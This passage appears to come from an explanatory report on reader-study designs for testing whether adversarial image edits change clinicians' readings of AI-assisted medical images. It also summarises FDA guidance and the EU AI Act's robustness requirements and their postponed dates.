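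| What each reader sees | Readings | Gaps between sessions | Can researchers see individual readers change their answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions | 3,000 | 2 | Yes, for every patient |
| The original and one other version, chosen at random | 2,000 | 1 | Yes, for about half the patients with each version |
| One version, chosen at random | 1,000 | 0 | No |

The design with the fewest readings can't measure excess divergence directly because it doesn't show whether a reader changed an answer. It can compare how often readers say "yes" to each version, but changes in opposite directions may cancel out. A statistical model like Makino and colleagues' can estimate the missing readings, but the result depends on the model's assumptions. The middle design is a reasonable compromise for most safety tests because it saves a third of the readings and still includes control re-reads.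 Half the readers can start with the second version to balance the order.

### What regulators ask for

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers reader studies and other evidence of clinical performance. It is for companies that want to market computer-assisted detection software, which draws attention to possible abnormalities in an image. It concerns 510(k) submissions, in which a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It also applies to the detection part of products that combine detection and diagnosis. An appendix discusses sources of bias in reader studies that use existing images. The recommendations are not binding, and FDA allows companies to use another approach if it meets the legal requirements.

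FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers AI-enabled medical devices more broadly. It is a draft marked "Not for implementation", and FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. FDA intends the final version to recommend what companies should include in a marketing submission and how they should manage a device from design through maintenance. The draft's appendices cover usability evaluation and include an example of a model card, a short summary of a model. Both documents contain only recommendations, so neither requires a company to run a reader study on adversarial edits.

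The European Union's AI Act addresses such edits more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples. As adopted in 2024, the Act counts AI in medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device.

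These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 15 does not set a maximum flip rate or require agreement with clinicians, so a developer who relies on a reader study would still have to justify the study's design and margins.
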